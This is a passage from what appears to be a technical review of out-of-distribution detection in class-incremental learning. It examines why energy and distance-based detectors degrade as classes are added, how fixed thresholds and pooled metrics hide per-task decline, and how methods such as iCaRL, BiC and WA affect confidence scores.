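These studies describe the failure differently. ElAraby and colleagues describe scores for known images falling towards those for unknown images, which stay the same. Miao and colleagues also find that the network is overconfident when it assigns unknown images to new classes. He and Zhu (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning*, argue that the bias towards new classes raises the outputs for both known and unknown images, which narrows the difference between them.

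The first two accounts are compatible because energy and softmax confidence measure different things, and confidence can rise while energy stays the same. Suppose a network that has learned two classes gives an unknown image a logit of 6.3 for each. The energy is 7.0 and the MSP is 0.50. After four more tasks, the same image has a logit of 6.9 for a new class and 2.45 for each of the other nine classes. Its energy is still 7.0, but its MSP has risen to 0.90.

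The prior shift would also produce both of Miao and colleagues' findings, since it moves probability from old classes to new ones whether or not the image belongs to a new class. Their attempted fix provides some further support. They retrained an extra classifier head with one correction for old classes and another for unknown images near the new classes, and each correction improved AUROC on its own.

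He and Zhu's evidence is indirect, because they don't measure the outputs for known and unknown images separately. They divided each class's logit by the size of its weights, to remove the advantage of new classes, and tested the result on CIFAR-100 with the next task's classes as the unknown images. With ten classes per task and five runs, the average AUROC of MSP rose from 68.5% to 71.3%. This gain doesn't show that bias towards new classes had lowered the AUROC, because dividing the logits also changes their overall scale, which affects MSP even in a network with no bias. ODIN, a detector that rescales all logits equally and slightly alters the input image, reached 71.5% in the same test.

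The studies also used different datasets and numbers of tasks, so some of the disagreement may come from those differences rather than the choice of score. Computing both scores on the same saved networks would settle much of it, especially if the unknown images' energy were split into the contributions of old and new outputs. The split could show that the total stays constant because a rise in the new outputs offsets a fall in the old ones.

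### Whether the growing head is to blame

ElAraby and colleagues attribute the gap between old-class and new-class scores to the growing head, but their experiment with 16 fixed clusters doesn't separate the head's effect from that of training. Because the data stay the same in the experiment, they also conclude that the gap arises without any change in representation.

The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. The network is a small multilayer perceptron that computes internal features from the cluster coordinates, and training on each task can change those features even though the clusters stay fixed. ElAraby and colleagues also don't say whether the network rehearses old examples, which matters because only rehearsal would raise the old logits again.

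The gap of about 18 units also doesn't measure how well the network can distinguish old or new tasks from unknown points, because it is based only on the outputs of known tasks.

Sequentially training a head that has all 16 outputs from the start would separate the effect of growth from that of sequential training. If the gap still appeared, growth couldn't be its cause. The reverse test is to let the head grow but train it at every step on equal numbers of examples from all classes so far. A gap would then be evidence that growth causes it.

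The gradient suggests that the first test would still produce a gap. In a full-size head, every image seen before a future class's task arrives pushes that class's output down. In the lorry example, the logit is 3 for "bus" and 0 for the nine other old classes. If the ten new outputs have just been added and are also at 0, the old classes hold 74% of the probability. If the outputs were there from the start and earlier training has lowered them to −5, the old classes hold 99.8%. The first training step on the lorry therefore pushes the old logits down harder in the full-size head than in one that has just grown.

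Van de Ven and colleagues found that full-size and expanding heads classify about equally well, which fits this expectation but doesn't test it on confidence scores. No one has yet run the test on energies, but the evidence so far favours imbalanced training as the main cause of the falling scores. Adding outputs to the head also changes the scores arithmetically, but for energy this effect works in the opposite direction.

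Batch normalisation is another possible cause. Many ResNets use it to rescale their internal values, and at test time it relies on averages collected during recent training, when new classes dominate. ElAraby and colleagues checked this with a vision transformer, which normalises each image separately. Bringing the energies of different tasks to a common level still raised iCaRL's average AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 54.5% to 58.0%. The experiment used one seed and doesn't measure the drift directly, but it suggests that the problem also occurs without batch normalisation.

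### Where iCaRL's accuracy comes from

iCaRL, as Rebuffi and colleagues designed it, assigns labels by the nearest class average rather than by the classifier head's output. If the CIFAR-10 run measured accuracy this way, its steady accuracy and falling AUROC don't show that the head can keep recognising old classes while its energies become useless for detection.

ElAraby and colleagues took their methods from Avalanche, an open-source library for continual learning. Avalanche's iCaRL also keeps a separate classifier made of class averages for evaluation. They don't specify which classifier they used, but the steady accuracy probably comes from the class averages and the falling energy from the head. If so, the features of first-task images remained usable, though the head might have started to misclassify those images as their energies fell.

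The same uncertainty affects comparisons with other methods. WA, which rescales the weights of new classes and classifies with its head, had almost the same average accuracy on CIFAR-10 as iCaRL, at 80.2% against 80.9%. Its energy score had an average AUROC of 78.1%, compared with 65.9% for iCaRL, over three seeds. If iCaRL's accuracy comes from class averages, its head may be less accurate than WA's, which could explain part of the difference in AUROC. If the heads were equally accurate, this difference would be good evidence that a network's classification accuracy does not determine how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs.

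The fall in energy doesn't depend on this question. ElAraby and colleagues plotted the fall for four methods, at least three of which classify with the head. For iCaRL, measuring the head's own accuracy on first-task images after every task would show whether it still classified them correctly while their energies fell.

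## How new classes crowd the feature space

Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour detectors get worse as a learner adds classes, even though they don't use the logits and so can't be affected by falling scores in the classifier head. ElAraby and colleagues attribute this to manifold crowding, in which new classes fill parts of the feature space that used to be empty. Unknown images that were once far from every known class then end up close to one.

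### From a distance to a score

The Mahalanobis detector stores the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ for the spread of features around those averages. Its score is the negative of the smallest squared distance to any class average:

S(x) = −min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance makes a deviation count for more in directions where known images vary little. A deviation of 2 units adds 1 to the squared distance if the standard deviation in that direction is 2, but 16 if it is 0.5.

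This formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that their network's features failed a statistical test of that assumption. Their detector instead stores the features of the training images. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores an image by the negative distance from its vector to the k-th nearest stored vector, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100. On a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 at once, its average FPR@95 was 29.15%, compared with 37.94% for Mahalanobis.

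### What the detector has to update

Adding a class is easy if the feature extractor stays fixed. The Mahalanobis detector computes the new class's average and can update the shared covariance matrix from running totals, because that matrix is a weighted mean of the per-class covariances. The nearest-neighbour detector stores the new images' features. With a ResNet-32, which produces 64 features per image, the Mahalanobis detector stores about 10,500 numbers for CIFAR-100's 100 class averages and the covariance matrix, while the nearest-neighbour detector stores 3.2 million for all 50,000 training images.

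Training on new classes usually changes the feature extractor, so the stored class averages become outdated. An image from a known class can then look unfamiliar only because the detector compares its new features with an old average. Gupta and colleagues note that methods based on class averages therefore tend to recompute them from stored examples after each task. This requires storing images, since the old features alone don't show how the updated network would represent those images.

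A small replay buffer makes the recomputed statistics unreliable. With 2,000 stored images split evenly across 100 classes, each class has 20. Those 20 feature vectors can vary around their average in at most 19 of the 64 directions, so the covariance of a single class has no inverse, and the detector has to pool the covariance across classes. The nearest-neighbour detector is also affected when k is larger than the number of stored images per class. If k is 50, at least 30 of a known image's 50 nearest neighbours belong to other classes. The image's score can then depend more on how close those classes are than on how well the image fits its own.

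The stored images also become unrepresentative because the network trains on them repeatedly. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) studied replay with convolutional networks and vision transformers on three image collections. They found that small buffers lead to rank-deficient covariances and class means that lie too far from the origin. They studied classification, but the same errors should affect a Mahalanobis detector. If a class's stored images are closer together in feature space than its unseen images, the detector underestimates the class's normal spread and may reject images that belong to it.

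Outdated or badly estimated statistics can make a distance detector fail even if unknown images are no closer to the known classes than before. Evidence for crowding has to rule out both these errors and movement of the old features.

### The shrinking distance to known images

ElAraby and colleagues measured crowding while iCaRL learned CIFAR-10 two classes at a time, using house numbers from SVHN as the unknown images. For each unknown image, they computed the Euclidean distance to the nearest known image in feature space. The median distance fell with every task, from 2.20 after the first to 1.59 after the fifth, a drop of 28%. In two-dimensional plots of the features, the unknown images started at the edge of the space and ended up surrounded by known classes.

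ElAraby and colleagues checked whether the old classes had moved using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how similar the images' features are to one another before and after further training. By this measure, iCaRL's old features drifted little. They conclude that the distances shrank because new classes occupied the space, not because old ones moved.

They also found that, across continual-learning methods, feature drift correlated strongly with the loss of classification accuracy (r = 0.88) but only weakly with OOD forgetting (r = 0.365, p = 0.27). OOD forgetting is the fall in a task's AUROC between the moment the network learned it and the end of the sequence. The weaker correlation and its p-value imply only 11 data points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.8, so feature drift could still matter a good deal for detection.

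The 28% drop has at least two other possible explanations. One is the number of known images, because a larger collection usually contains a closer match, even if all the additions come from the old classes. If images filled a d-dimensional region evenly, five times as many would multiply the typical nearest distance by 5^(−1/d), which is a 28% drop for d = 5. Real features don't fill a region evenly, but the calculation shows that a fair comparison needs the same number of known images after every task.

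The other is the scale of the features. Two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart, so a median distance of 2.20 means ElAraby and colleagues didn't scale the features to unit length. If training multiplied every feature by 0.72, all distances would shrink by 28% without changing their order. CKA would show no drift, because it ignores uniform scaling. Smaller features would also lower the logits, but a 28% reduction would only take a logit from 18 to 13, not 6.

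A simple check would be to take the network after the fifth task and compute the distances using known images from the first task alone, then add images from the other tasks one task at a time. The features would stay fixed, so any drop would come from the added images. Repeating this with the same total number of images at each step would remove the effect of a larger collection. Any part of the original 28% drop that the added images don't explain would have to come from changes in the features.

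### When a shorter distance causes errors

Suppose the features are fixed, r_old(x) is the distance from a test image to the nearest image of an old class, and r_new(x) is the distance to the nearest image of a new class. After the expansion, the nearest-neighbour distance is:

r(x) = min(r_old(x), r_new(x))

The nearest distance after the expansion can never exceed r_old(x), the distance before it, whether x is known or unknown. The same holds for the distance to the k-th neighbour and for the Mahalanobis distance with a fixed covariance. We should therefore expect distances for unknown images to fall even if the detector still works perfectly. AUROC falls only if the expansion changes how unknown images rank relative to known ones.

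Suppose three test images from the first task lie 0.5, 0.8 and 1.2 from their nearest stored image, and three unknown images lie 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 away. New classes reduce the unknown distances to 1.3, 1.6 and 1.9 and leave the known distances unchanged. The median unknown distance falls by 27%, but every unknown image is still farther away than every known one, so the AUROC stays at 100%.

If the third known image had been 1.7 away, the AUROC would have fallen from 100% to 78%, because two of the unknown images would now have smaller distances. A new class can also reduce that known image's distance. If one of the new training images were 1.0 away from it, the distance would drop to 1.0 and the AUROC would stay at 100%.

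ElAraby and colleagues measured only the distances from unknown images to known ones. To connect this with detection, we also need the distances from held-out known images to the stored ones, separately for each task. These would show whether the drop from 2.20 to 1.59 brings unknown images into the range where known images lie. A threshold set after the first task could start accepting unknown images even if they still rank farther away than known ones.

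### Overlapping classes and recentred distances

ElAraby and colleagues also created crowding deliberately in their artificial dataset of 16 clusters. The cluster centres lie on a sphere in 16 dimensions, and the unknown points lie around the origin. When they held the classifier head fixed and forced the clusters to overlap, the AUROC fell to about 50%, and their correction of the energy scores recovered almost none of the loss.

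This result shows what happens when known and unknown points are no longer separated, but not that class-incremental learning removes the separation. The experimenters rearranged the data directly in the artificial version, whereas in the CIFAR-10 run new classes are supposed to fill empty space while the old ones stay in place. If known and unknown points overlap completely, no score computed from them can do better than chance.

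In a second test, they applied the idea behind their energy correction to distances, normalising the distance to the nearest class prototype (a representative point in feature space) separately for each task. Average AUROC fell by 0.76 points, whereas the energy correction had raised it by 3.1. The normalisation should have helped if the only problem had been that distances for some tasks were generally too large.

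Recentring can't help when a known and an unknown image lie equally close to the same task's prototypes. If both distances are 1.5 and the correction subtracts 0.4, both become 1.1. Recentring can only change the relative order of images that the detector matches to different tasks. Crowding would therefore produce the small loss, but so would poor features or prototypes that describe their classes badly. A prototype also ignores the shape of its class, so the test is weaker evidence about Mahalanobis and k-nearest-neighbour scores, which account for shape in different ways.

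### Detection with frozen features

Freezing the feature extractor keeps features from moving and averages from becoming outdated. In *incDFM*, Rios, Ahuja and colleagues used a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They started with two classes and added one at a time, testing at each step whether a detector could separate the next class from those it had already seen.

The Mahalanobis detector did poorly even when Rios and colleagues updated it with correctly labelled examples of each new class. Its average AUROC was 75.8% on CIFAR-10 and 58.8% on CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 broad groups. Distance-based detection can therefore be weak even when the features don't move. These averages don't show that new classes caused the weakness, though, because the next class from the same dataset may be hard to recognise from the start. In a separate test with all of CIFAR-10 as the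 known data and SVHN as the unknown data, the same kind of detector reached 93.1%.

Their own detector, incDFM, stores a separate set of directions for each class and measures how badly those directions reconstruct an image's features. It never alters the directions for old classes. Its average AUROC was 98.2% on CIFAR-10 and 95.4% on CIFAR-100, with little or no decline as classes arrived. However, it has an advantage over an ordinary detector because it examines a whole batch of unlabelled images, half of them from the new class. It models the new class using the images it scores as most likely to be new, then judges the rest. Without that step, the averages were 74.0% and 63.8%.

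The frozen features thus contained enough information to separate each new class from the old ones, but distance to the old classes captured only part of that information. A low AUROC from a distance detector doesn't prove that known and unknown images overlap in feature space.

### Old classes that move into unknown territory

Lanzillotta and colleagues describe a different failure, in which old classes move towards the region where the network places unknown images. They consider the subspace spanned by the differences between the class averages in the current training data. Images of classes the network has never learned lie, on average, at right angles to this subspace. When the researchers trained on CIFAR-100 without replay, the averages of old classes lost almost all of their component within the subspace soon after a new task began, so by this measure forgotten classes looked the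 same as classes not yet learned.

What remains of an old class's average then lies outside the subspace, where training no longer reinforces it. Under their assumptions, weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) multiplies this remainder by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the penalty's strength. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the remainder halves in about 14,000 steps.

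Even a small replay buffer largely preserves the separation between old classes. Lanzillotta and colleagues tested this by training a new linear classifier on the frozen features of old tasks, and it could still separate the classes when the network's own head could not. This fits the low drift in the iCaRL run. But a classifier can separate cats from buses without a boundary around either class, so the result doesn't show whether the features still separate both from unknown images.

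### How much room the classes need

Late in training, classifiers tend towards an arrangement called neural collapse. The features of each class contract towards their average, and the class averages spread out at equal angles around their common centre. If each of K averages lies at distance R from the centre, any two of them are R√(2K/(K − 1)) apart. This distance is 2R with two classes, 1.49R with ten and 1.42R with 100, so the known classes do get closer together as more are added, but most of the decrease comes with the first ten.

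An unknown image at right angles to this arrangement, at distance s from the centre, is √(R² + s²) from every class average. This distance doesn't depend on K, so in the ideal case adding classes would not bring unknown images any closer to the class averages, as long as R and s stayed the same and enough dimensions remained.

Placing K classes at equal angles to one another takes K − 1 dimensions. CIFAR-10's ten classes need only nine of the 64 in a ResNet-32's feature space, so a simple shortage of dimensions can't explain the crowding there. ElAraby and colleagues compare crowding with superposition, in which limited capacity forces a network to represent several features along shared directions. The comparison fits CIFAR-100 better, because from the seventh task onwards there are at least 70 classes, and 64 dimensions can hold only 65 at equal angles. Real networks also fall short of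 full neural collapse, and the remaining variation within each class takes up space too.

If tighter classes leave more room for unknown images, they should improve detection. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, tested this on networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes at once. Across the layers of one network, stronger collapse correlated with better detection (r = 0.77). They also inserted extra layers before the classifier to encourage collapse. Fixing the weights of those layers in an equal-angle pattern, instead of training them, tightened the classes and lowered the average FPR@95 from 74.00% to 65.10%.

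But tightness isn't the whole explanation. With one extra layer instead of two, the classes were slightly tighter, but the FPR@95 was 87.37%. In a small vision transformer, the full method made the classes looser but still reduced the FPR@95 from 90.17% to 83.16%. All these tests used the energy score, so they don't show directly that collapse helps a distance detector.

Collapse also makes features less useful for learning new classes. Harun and colleagues trained classifiers on eight other image collections, using features from different layers of the same network. The average error was 41.85% with features from before the extra layers and 66.36% with the more collapsed features after them. Compressing the known classes may leave more room for unknown images, but it can also discard details the network needs to tell future classes apart.

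## How a fixed threshold fails and how the failure is measured

Falling logits and crowded features both shift the scores of known and unknown inputs, but the threshold stays fixed. The harm depends on which scores shift, and the usual metrics do not always show it.

### Following one threshold

To set a threshold, an operator scores known-class images held out from training and picks a value that 95% of them exceed. This requires no images of unknown classes. With 1,000 held-out images, the threshold will usually reject between 3.7% and 6.4% of new known-class images. With only 20, the best available threshold is roughly the lowest score among them, and the true rejection rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 17%.

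On CIFAR-10, ElAraby and colleagues found that the mean energy of first-task images fell from about 18 to about 6. We can convert this fall into error rates if we assume that energies are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 4 and that the first task's mean falls by 3 with each new task. We also assume that unknown images always average 7, the middle of their measured range. A threshold that keeps 95% of first-task images at the start is then 11.4.

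| Tasks learned | Mean energy of first task | First-task images rejected, threshold kept | Unknown images accepted, threshold reset | AUROC for first task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 5% | 13% | 97% |
| 2 | 15 | 19% | 36% | 92% |
| 3 | 12 | 44% | 65% | 81% |
| 4 | 9 | 73% | 87% | 64% |
| 5 | 6 | 91% | 97% | 43% |

The original threshold accepts 13% of unknown images throughout, so an operator who checks only that rate would miss the drop in performance, which is confined to the old classes.

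ElAraby and colleagues conclude from the mean energies that a threshold set after the first task later rejects known images, but they don't count the rejections. The AUROC they measured fell by 35 points, compared with 54 in this example, so real energies probably spread more widely than the example assumes. A threshold can also fail by accepting unknown inputs, as in the earlier example with 90 untrained outputs, where the energy threshold ended up accepting every input.

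### What resetting can repair

Resetting the threshold means choosing it again after each task, using the current scores of known images. If training lowered the energy of every known and unknown image by 7, the old threshold of 11.4 would reject 54% of first-task images. A new threshold of 4.4 would restore the original error rates of 5% and 13%. Resetting can restore the original error rates after any change that preserves the order of all the scores.

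In the table, only the energies of known images fall, so resetting the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. After the third task, it cuts the share of first-task images rejected from 44% to 5% but raises the share of unknown images accepted from 13% to 65%. No threshold can restore both the original 5% and 13%, because the scores of known and unknown images now overlap more.

The operator also needs suitable images from the old classes, which may not exist. He and Zhu allow a detector to use the training data of the latest task plus any stored examples from earlier ones. Udayangani and colleagues store no old images, so their detector could use only the latest task's data. If each new task starts at a mean energy of 18, as the first one did, a threshold set on the latest task alone would again be 11.4. After five tasks, it would reject 91% of first-task images, the same share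 as if the operator had never reset it.

Stored images are better than none for setting the threshold, but after repeated training they may score higher than unseen images of the same classes. If they score 2 points higher on average, a threshold that keeps 95% of them rejects 13% of unseen images. The operator could avoid this by keeping some stored images out of training. Gupta and colleagues describe how BiC already sets aside part of its memory, though it uses those images to fit the correction between old and new outputs.

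### How a pooled threshold hides a lost task

A class-incremental learner has no task identities at test time, so it normally applies one threshold to all tasks. Suppose it has learned CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, with 1,000 test images each, and the threshold keeps 95% of the 10,000 images and rejects 500. If all 500 come from the first task, the learner rejects half of that task's images and none from the other nine, yet still meets its 95% target.

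With T tasks of equal size, a threshold that meets a 95% target can still reject up to 5% × T of any single task, which is a quarter of a task when there are five and an entire task when there are 20. In practice, tasks rarely make up equal shares of the inputs. If a malware family accounts for 2% of incoming files, the threshold could reject all of it, plus another 3% of incoming files from elsewhere, and still meet the target.

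The threshold rejects the most images from the lowest-scoring tasks, which tend to be the oldest. In the running example, suppose each task's mean energy starts at 18 and falls by 3 with each later task. After the fifth task, the means are 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18, from oldest to newest. A threshold of about 2.5 keeps 95% of all known images, but it rejects 19% of the first task's images and almost none of the fifth's. It also accepts 87% of unknown images.

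### Pooled AUROC and pooled FPR@95

AUROC compares a random known image with a random unknown one. If a share w_i of the known test images comes from task i, we can pick the random known image by first picking a task with probability w_i and then an image from it. For a fixed set of unknown images, this gives:

AUROC = Σ_i w_i · AUROC_i

The pooled AUROC is therefore the weighted mean of the per-task values. In the five-task example, those values are 43%, 64%, 81%, 92% and 97%, and their mean and the pooled AUROC are both 75.5%.

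FPR@95 doesn't average in this way, because each per-task value uses its own threshold. The pooled version uses a single threshold τ, which has to satisfy:

Σ_i w_i · TPR_i(τ) = 0.95

Here TPR_i(τ) is the share of task i's images that score at least τ. In the same example, the mean of the five per-task FPR@95 values is 60%, but the pooled FPR@95 is 87%. The pooled value is higher because the low-scoring tasks lower the shared threshold, which then accepts unknown images that the newer tasks' much stricter thresholds would have rejected.

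The pooled value can also overstate how well the detector works. In the example of CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, suppose that half of the first task's images score below every unknown image, while all other known images score above every unknown one. A threshold just above the unknown images keeps exactly 95% of the known ones, so the pooled FPR@95 is 0%. The pooled AUROC is 95%. The problem is visible only in the first task's own figures, an AUROC of 50% and an FPR@95 of 100%.

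Neither measure uses the operator's threshold, so calculating them separately for each task doesn't reveal a misplaced threshold either. If every energy falls by 7, both measures stay the same, but the old threshold goes from rejecting 5% of first-task images to 54%. To detect this, an experimenter would have to fix the threshold after one task and then report, after every later task, the share of each task's images it rejects and the share of unknown images it accepts.

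The main results of ElAraby and colleagues, Miao and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues, Udayangani and colleagues, and He and Zhu don't include such a test. They all use AUROC, FPR@95 and similar measures, recalculated at each step. Gupta and colleagues mention a 2025 method by Liu and colleagues that replaces choosing a threshold with a series of statistical tests, but that method is designed to predict which task an input belongs to.

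### Measuring the decline of each task

ElAraby and colleagues define two measures that follow detection through the sequence. Write AUROC(i, t) for the AUROC on task i's images after the network has learned task t. With n tasks numbered from 1, the OOD forgetting of task i is:

D_i = AUROC(i, i) − AUROC(i, n)

Average OOD forgetting is the mean over every task except the last, which has had no time to decline:

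D_avg = (D_1 + … + D_{n−1}) / (n − 1)

The average incremental AUROC takes the mean over all tasks learned so far at each step, then the mean over the steps:

Avg AUROC = (1/n) Σ_t (1/t) Σ_{i≤t} AUROC(i, t)

If there are several collections of unknown images, each AUROC(i, t) is already an average over them. Here is an invented sequence of three tasks:

| Known images from | After task 1 | After task 2 | After task 3 | OOD forgetting |
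|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | 78% | 66% | 24 points |
| Task 2 | – | 88% | 77% | 11 points |
| Task 3 | – | – | 89% | – |
| Mean | 90% | 83% | 77.3% | 17.5 points |

The D_avg is 17.5 points, and the average incremental AUROC is the mean of 90%, 83% and 77.3%, or 83.4%.

Suppose a second learner ends with the same three values, 66%, 77% and 89%, but started with only 70% on the first task and 79% on the second. Its final score is also 77.3%, so a test at the end of the sequence can't show that the first learner lost an ability to detect unknown inputs that the second never had much of. Correcting for drifting scores might help the first learner, but there is little to restore in the second.

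D_avg distinguishes the two learners, but used alone, it ranks the worse one higher. If the second learner scored 68% on the first task after learning the second task, its D_avg is 3 points and its average incremental AUROC is 73.6%. Its D_avg is low because its scores were lower to begin with, so it had less to lose. D_i also ignores everything between its two endpoints, so a task whose score drops from 90% to 60% and recovers to 88% has an OOD forgetting of only 2 points.

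The average incremental AUROC includes the steps in between, but it gives early tasks more weight. With three tasks, the first appears in all three steps and carries 61% of the weight, while the last carries 11%. With ten tasks, the first carries 29% and the last 1%. The average can also be much higher than the final AUROC because it includes early steps, when the network has had little time to forget.

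Udayangani and colleagues report that on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs with 200 classes, a linear classifier head had an FPR@95 of 59.17% averaged over the sequence and 68.67% at the end. These figures combine runs with five, ten and 20 tasks. The second figure would matter more to someone deploying the final network.

Miao and colleagues tested OOD detection after every step. ElAraby and colleagues later built on that procedure, but they overstate the gap in earlier work when they write that existing protocols measure detection only at the final checkpoint. D_i adds a comparison of each task with its own earlier result. A pooled AUROC can stay level while an old task declines if the newest task does well enough to make up for it.

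### Outside collections and future classes

All these measures also depend on the choice of unknown inputs, and the studies choose them differently.

| Study | Unknown inputs | What changes between steps |
|---|---|---|
| ElAraby and colleagues | Outside image collections | Nothing |
| Miao and colleagues | Six outside image collections | The number of unknown images |
| Gupta and colleagues | All later tasks | The set of classes shrinks |
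| Udayangani and colleagues | The next task | The classes are different each time |
| He and Zhu | The next task | The classes are different each time |

Miao and colleagues keep the ratio of unknown to known test images constant by using a share t/T of each outside collection after task t of T. A collection of 10,000 images therefore contributes 1,000 after the first of ten tasks and all 10,000 after the last. In Gupta and colleagues' test, unknown images outnumber known ones nine to one after the first of ten tasks, even though they object that mixing the two in equal numbers makes unknown inputs more common than they are in reality.

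The ratio of known to unknown files doesn't affect AUROC or FPR@95, apart from sampling noise, but it does affect analysts' workload. Suppose a detector rejects 5% of known files and 87% of unknown ones. If half of all files are unknown, about 95% of the rejected files are unknown. If only 1% of all files are unknown, the proportion falls to 15%, and analysts spend most of their time on known files.

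The ratio also affects the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises how many of the accepted inputs are really known. He and Zhu tested MSP on CIFAR-100 with tasks of five, ten and 20 classes. Its AUROC barely changed, at 67.9%, 68.5% and 68.1%, but its AUPR fell from 94.7% to 89.9% and then 83.4%. AUPR fell mostly because known images make up a smaller share of the test when tasks are larger. A detector that guesses has an AUPR equal to that share, which averages 86%, 79% and 68% over the sequence when the next task is the unknown data. MSP's advantage over guessing therefore grows with task size.

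### Why future-class tests change difficulty at every step

The AUROC can change even if no score does, because the sets of known and unknown classes change. The pooled AUROC is a weighted mean over unknown classes for the same reason that it is one over known tasks. Suppose the network has learned buses and ten classes remain unknown. Lorries have an AUROC of 60% and the other nine classes have 95% each, so the average is 91.5%. If the network then learns lorries and the scores for the remaining classes stay the same, the average over the unknown classes rises to 95%, although the detector is no better at rejecting any of them.

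Testing against only the next task makes the jumps larger. If the next task contains only lorries, the AUROC is 60% at that step and could be 95% at the one after, so the order of the classes matters a good deal. Gupta and colleagues average over three class orders, and Udayangani and colleagues shuffle the tasks for each seed. Both methods even out some of the jumps but don't remove the trend from having more known classes at every step.

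An experimenter could set aside, say, 20 of CIFAR-100's classes and never train the network on them. These unknown images would resemble the known ones, as images from future classes do, but would stay the same at every step, like those from an outside collection.

### Near and far unknown images

Both ElAraby et al. and Miao et al. divide their out-of-distribution datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD, following OpenOOD, a benchmark for classifiers that learn all their classes at once. Near-OOD datasets differ from the known data mainly in which objects they show, while far-OOD datasets also look very different. For CIFAR-100, Miao et al. count CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small ImageNet-style photographs, as near-OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD.

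The "near" and "far" labels aren't a reliable guide to difficulty. When Miao and colleagues applied the energy score to iCaRL on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 71% for CIFAR-10 and 73% for Tiny ImageNet, the two near datasets. The far datasets included both the easiest test, handwritten digits at 87%, and the hardest, textures at 56%. The average across all six datasets was 70%, and replacing the textures with a second set of digits would raise it to 75% without any change to the network.

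Studies also differ in which datasets they label near-OOD and far-OOD. For networks trained on ImageNet, Miao and colleagues classify iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and OpenImage-O (varied everyday photographs) as near, but ElAraby and colleagues classify both as far. The two studies' near-OOD results on ImageNet therefore come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

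Similar AUROCs can mislead because they may come from different tests. For MSP on iCaRL, with CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, Gupta and colleagues report an average AUROC of 62.8% and ElAraby and colleagues report 61.5%, but one test uses future classes and the other uses outside datasets. Miao and colleagues also use outside datasets but report 67.8%. Pooling the tasks can't explain their higher figure, because tasks of equal size give the same AUROC whether they are pooled or averaged. The networks also differed, with iCaRL averaging 60.1% accuracy in Miao and colleagues' experiments and 53.0% in ElAraby and colleagues'.

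## The effect across continual-learning methods

Training with cross-entropy on new images lowers the logits of old classes without constraining their overall level. Continual-learning methods add penalties, stored examples or corrections, mostly to protect classification accuracy. Each method keeps a different part of the classifier stable, so each should affect the confidence scores differently.

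### Distillation and replay

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) stores no old images. Before each new task, it copies the network, then trains on the new images with a penalty whenever the current network's probabilities for the old classes differ from the copy's. This is called distillation.

Let q_c be the current network's probability for old class c, computed over the old classes alone, and let q*_c be the copy's. In its usual form, the penalty R has this derivative:

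∂R/∂z_c = q_c − q*_c

Both sets of probabilities sum to one, so the derivatives sum to zero. The penalty can therefore move the old logits relative to one another but can't directly raise their average, while cross-entropy on the new images keeps pushing the old logits down. LwF should preserve the differences between old logits as old energies fall. If energies fall by the same amount for known and unknown images, their ranking by energy doesn't change.

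iCaRL applies distillation to stored images as well as new ones. Its sigmoid loss barely reacts when high logits fall, so old energies should fall here too.

Dark Experience Replay stores each old image x together with the logits h(x) that the network gave it at the time. It adds a penalty proportional to the squared distance between the current logits and the stored ones:

‖z(x) − h(x)‖²

If all ten logits for a stored image fall by 12, this squared distance is 1,440, while the cross-entropy on the image stays the same. Dark Experience Replay's squared penalty therefore constrains the absolute scale of the logits for stored images, although ElAraby and colleagues write that the method doesn't. It should protect energy better than iCaRL or LwF. However, it protects unseen images of old classes only if the network generalises from the stored ones, and the stored logits contain no targets for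 outputs added later.

### Correcting the new outputs

BiC and WA both use replay and distillation, then adjust the outputs of the newest classes after training on each task. BiC, short for bias correction, learns a scale α and an offset β and applies them to the new logits:

z′_c = z_c for old classes

z′_c = α z_c + β for new classes

It fits these two numbers on a small held-out set of images, balanced across old and new classes, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

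WA, short for weight aligning, learns no extra parameters. It compares the average length of the old classes' weight rows with that of the new ones and rescales the new rows to match:

γ = (mean of ‖w_c‖ over old classes) / (mean of ‖w_c‖ over new classes)

w′_c = γ w_c for new classes

Ignoring the constant b_c, a logit is the product of the weight row's length, the feature vector's length, and the cosine of the angle between them. The new classes' longer rows therefore give them larger logits even when an image fits an old class equally well.

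Suppose BiC learns α = 0.8 and β = −1, and in WA the old rows have an average length of 2 and the new rows 3, so γ = 2/3. The table gives the largest logit for each of four images; all other logits are 0.

| Image | Before | After BiC | After WA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, old class | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Known, new class | 14 | 10.2 | 9.3 |
| Unknown, resembles a new class | 9 | 6.2 | 6 |
| Unknown, resembles an old class | 9 | 9 | 9 |

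Before correction, both unknown images score above the known image from an old class, and the AUROC of MaxLogit is 50%. Either correction moves one unknown image below the old-class image and raises the AUROC to 75%. The other unknown image stays above it because neither method changes the old logits. Both corrections should shrink the gap between old-class and new-class scores, but they should also narrow the margin between new classes and unknown images, and neither can raise old logits that have dropped. WA matches the new rows to the current length of the old ones, so if training has shortened the old rows, WA shortens the new ones too.

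### Expansion and frozen backbones

When a new task arrives, FOSTER freezes the existing network and adds a second feature extractor. With φ_old and φ_new as the two feature vectors, the logits are:

z_c = w_c · φ_old + v_c · φ_new for old classes

z_c = v_c · φ_new for new classes

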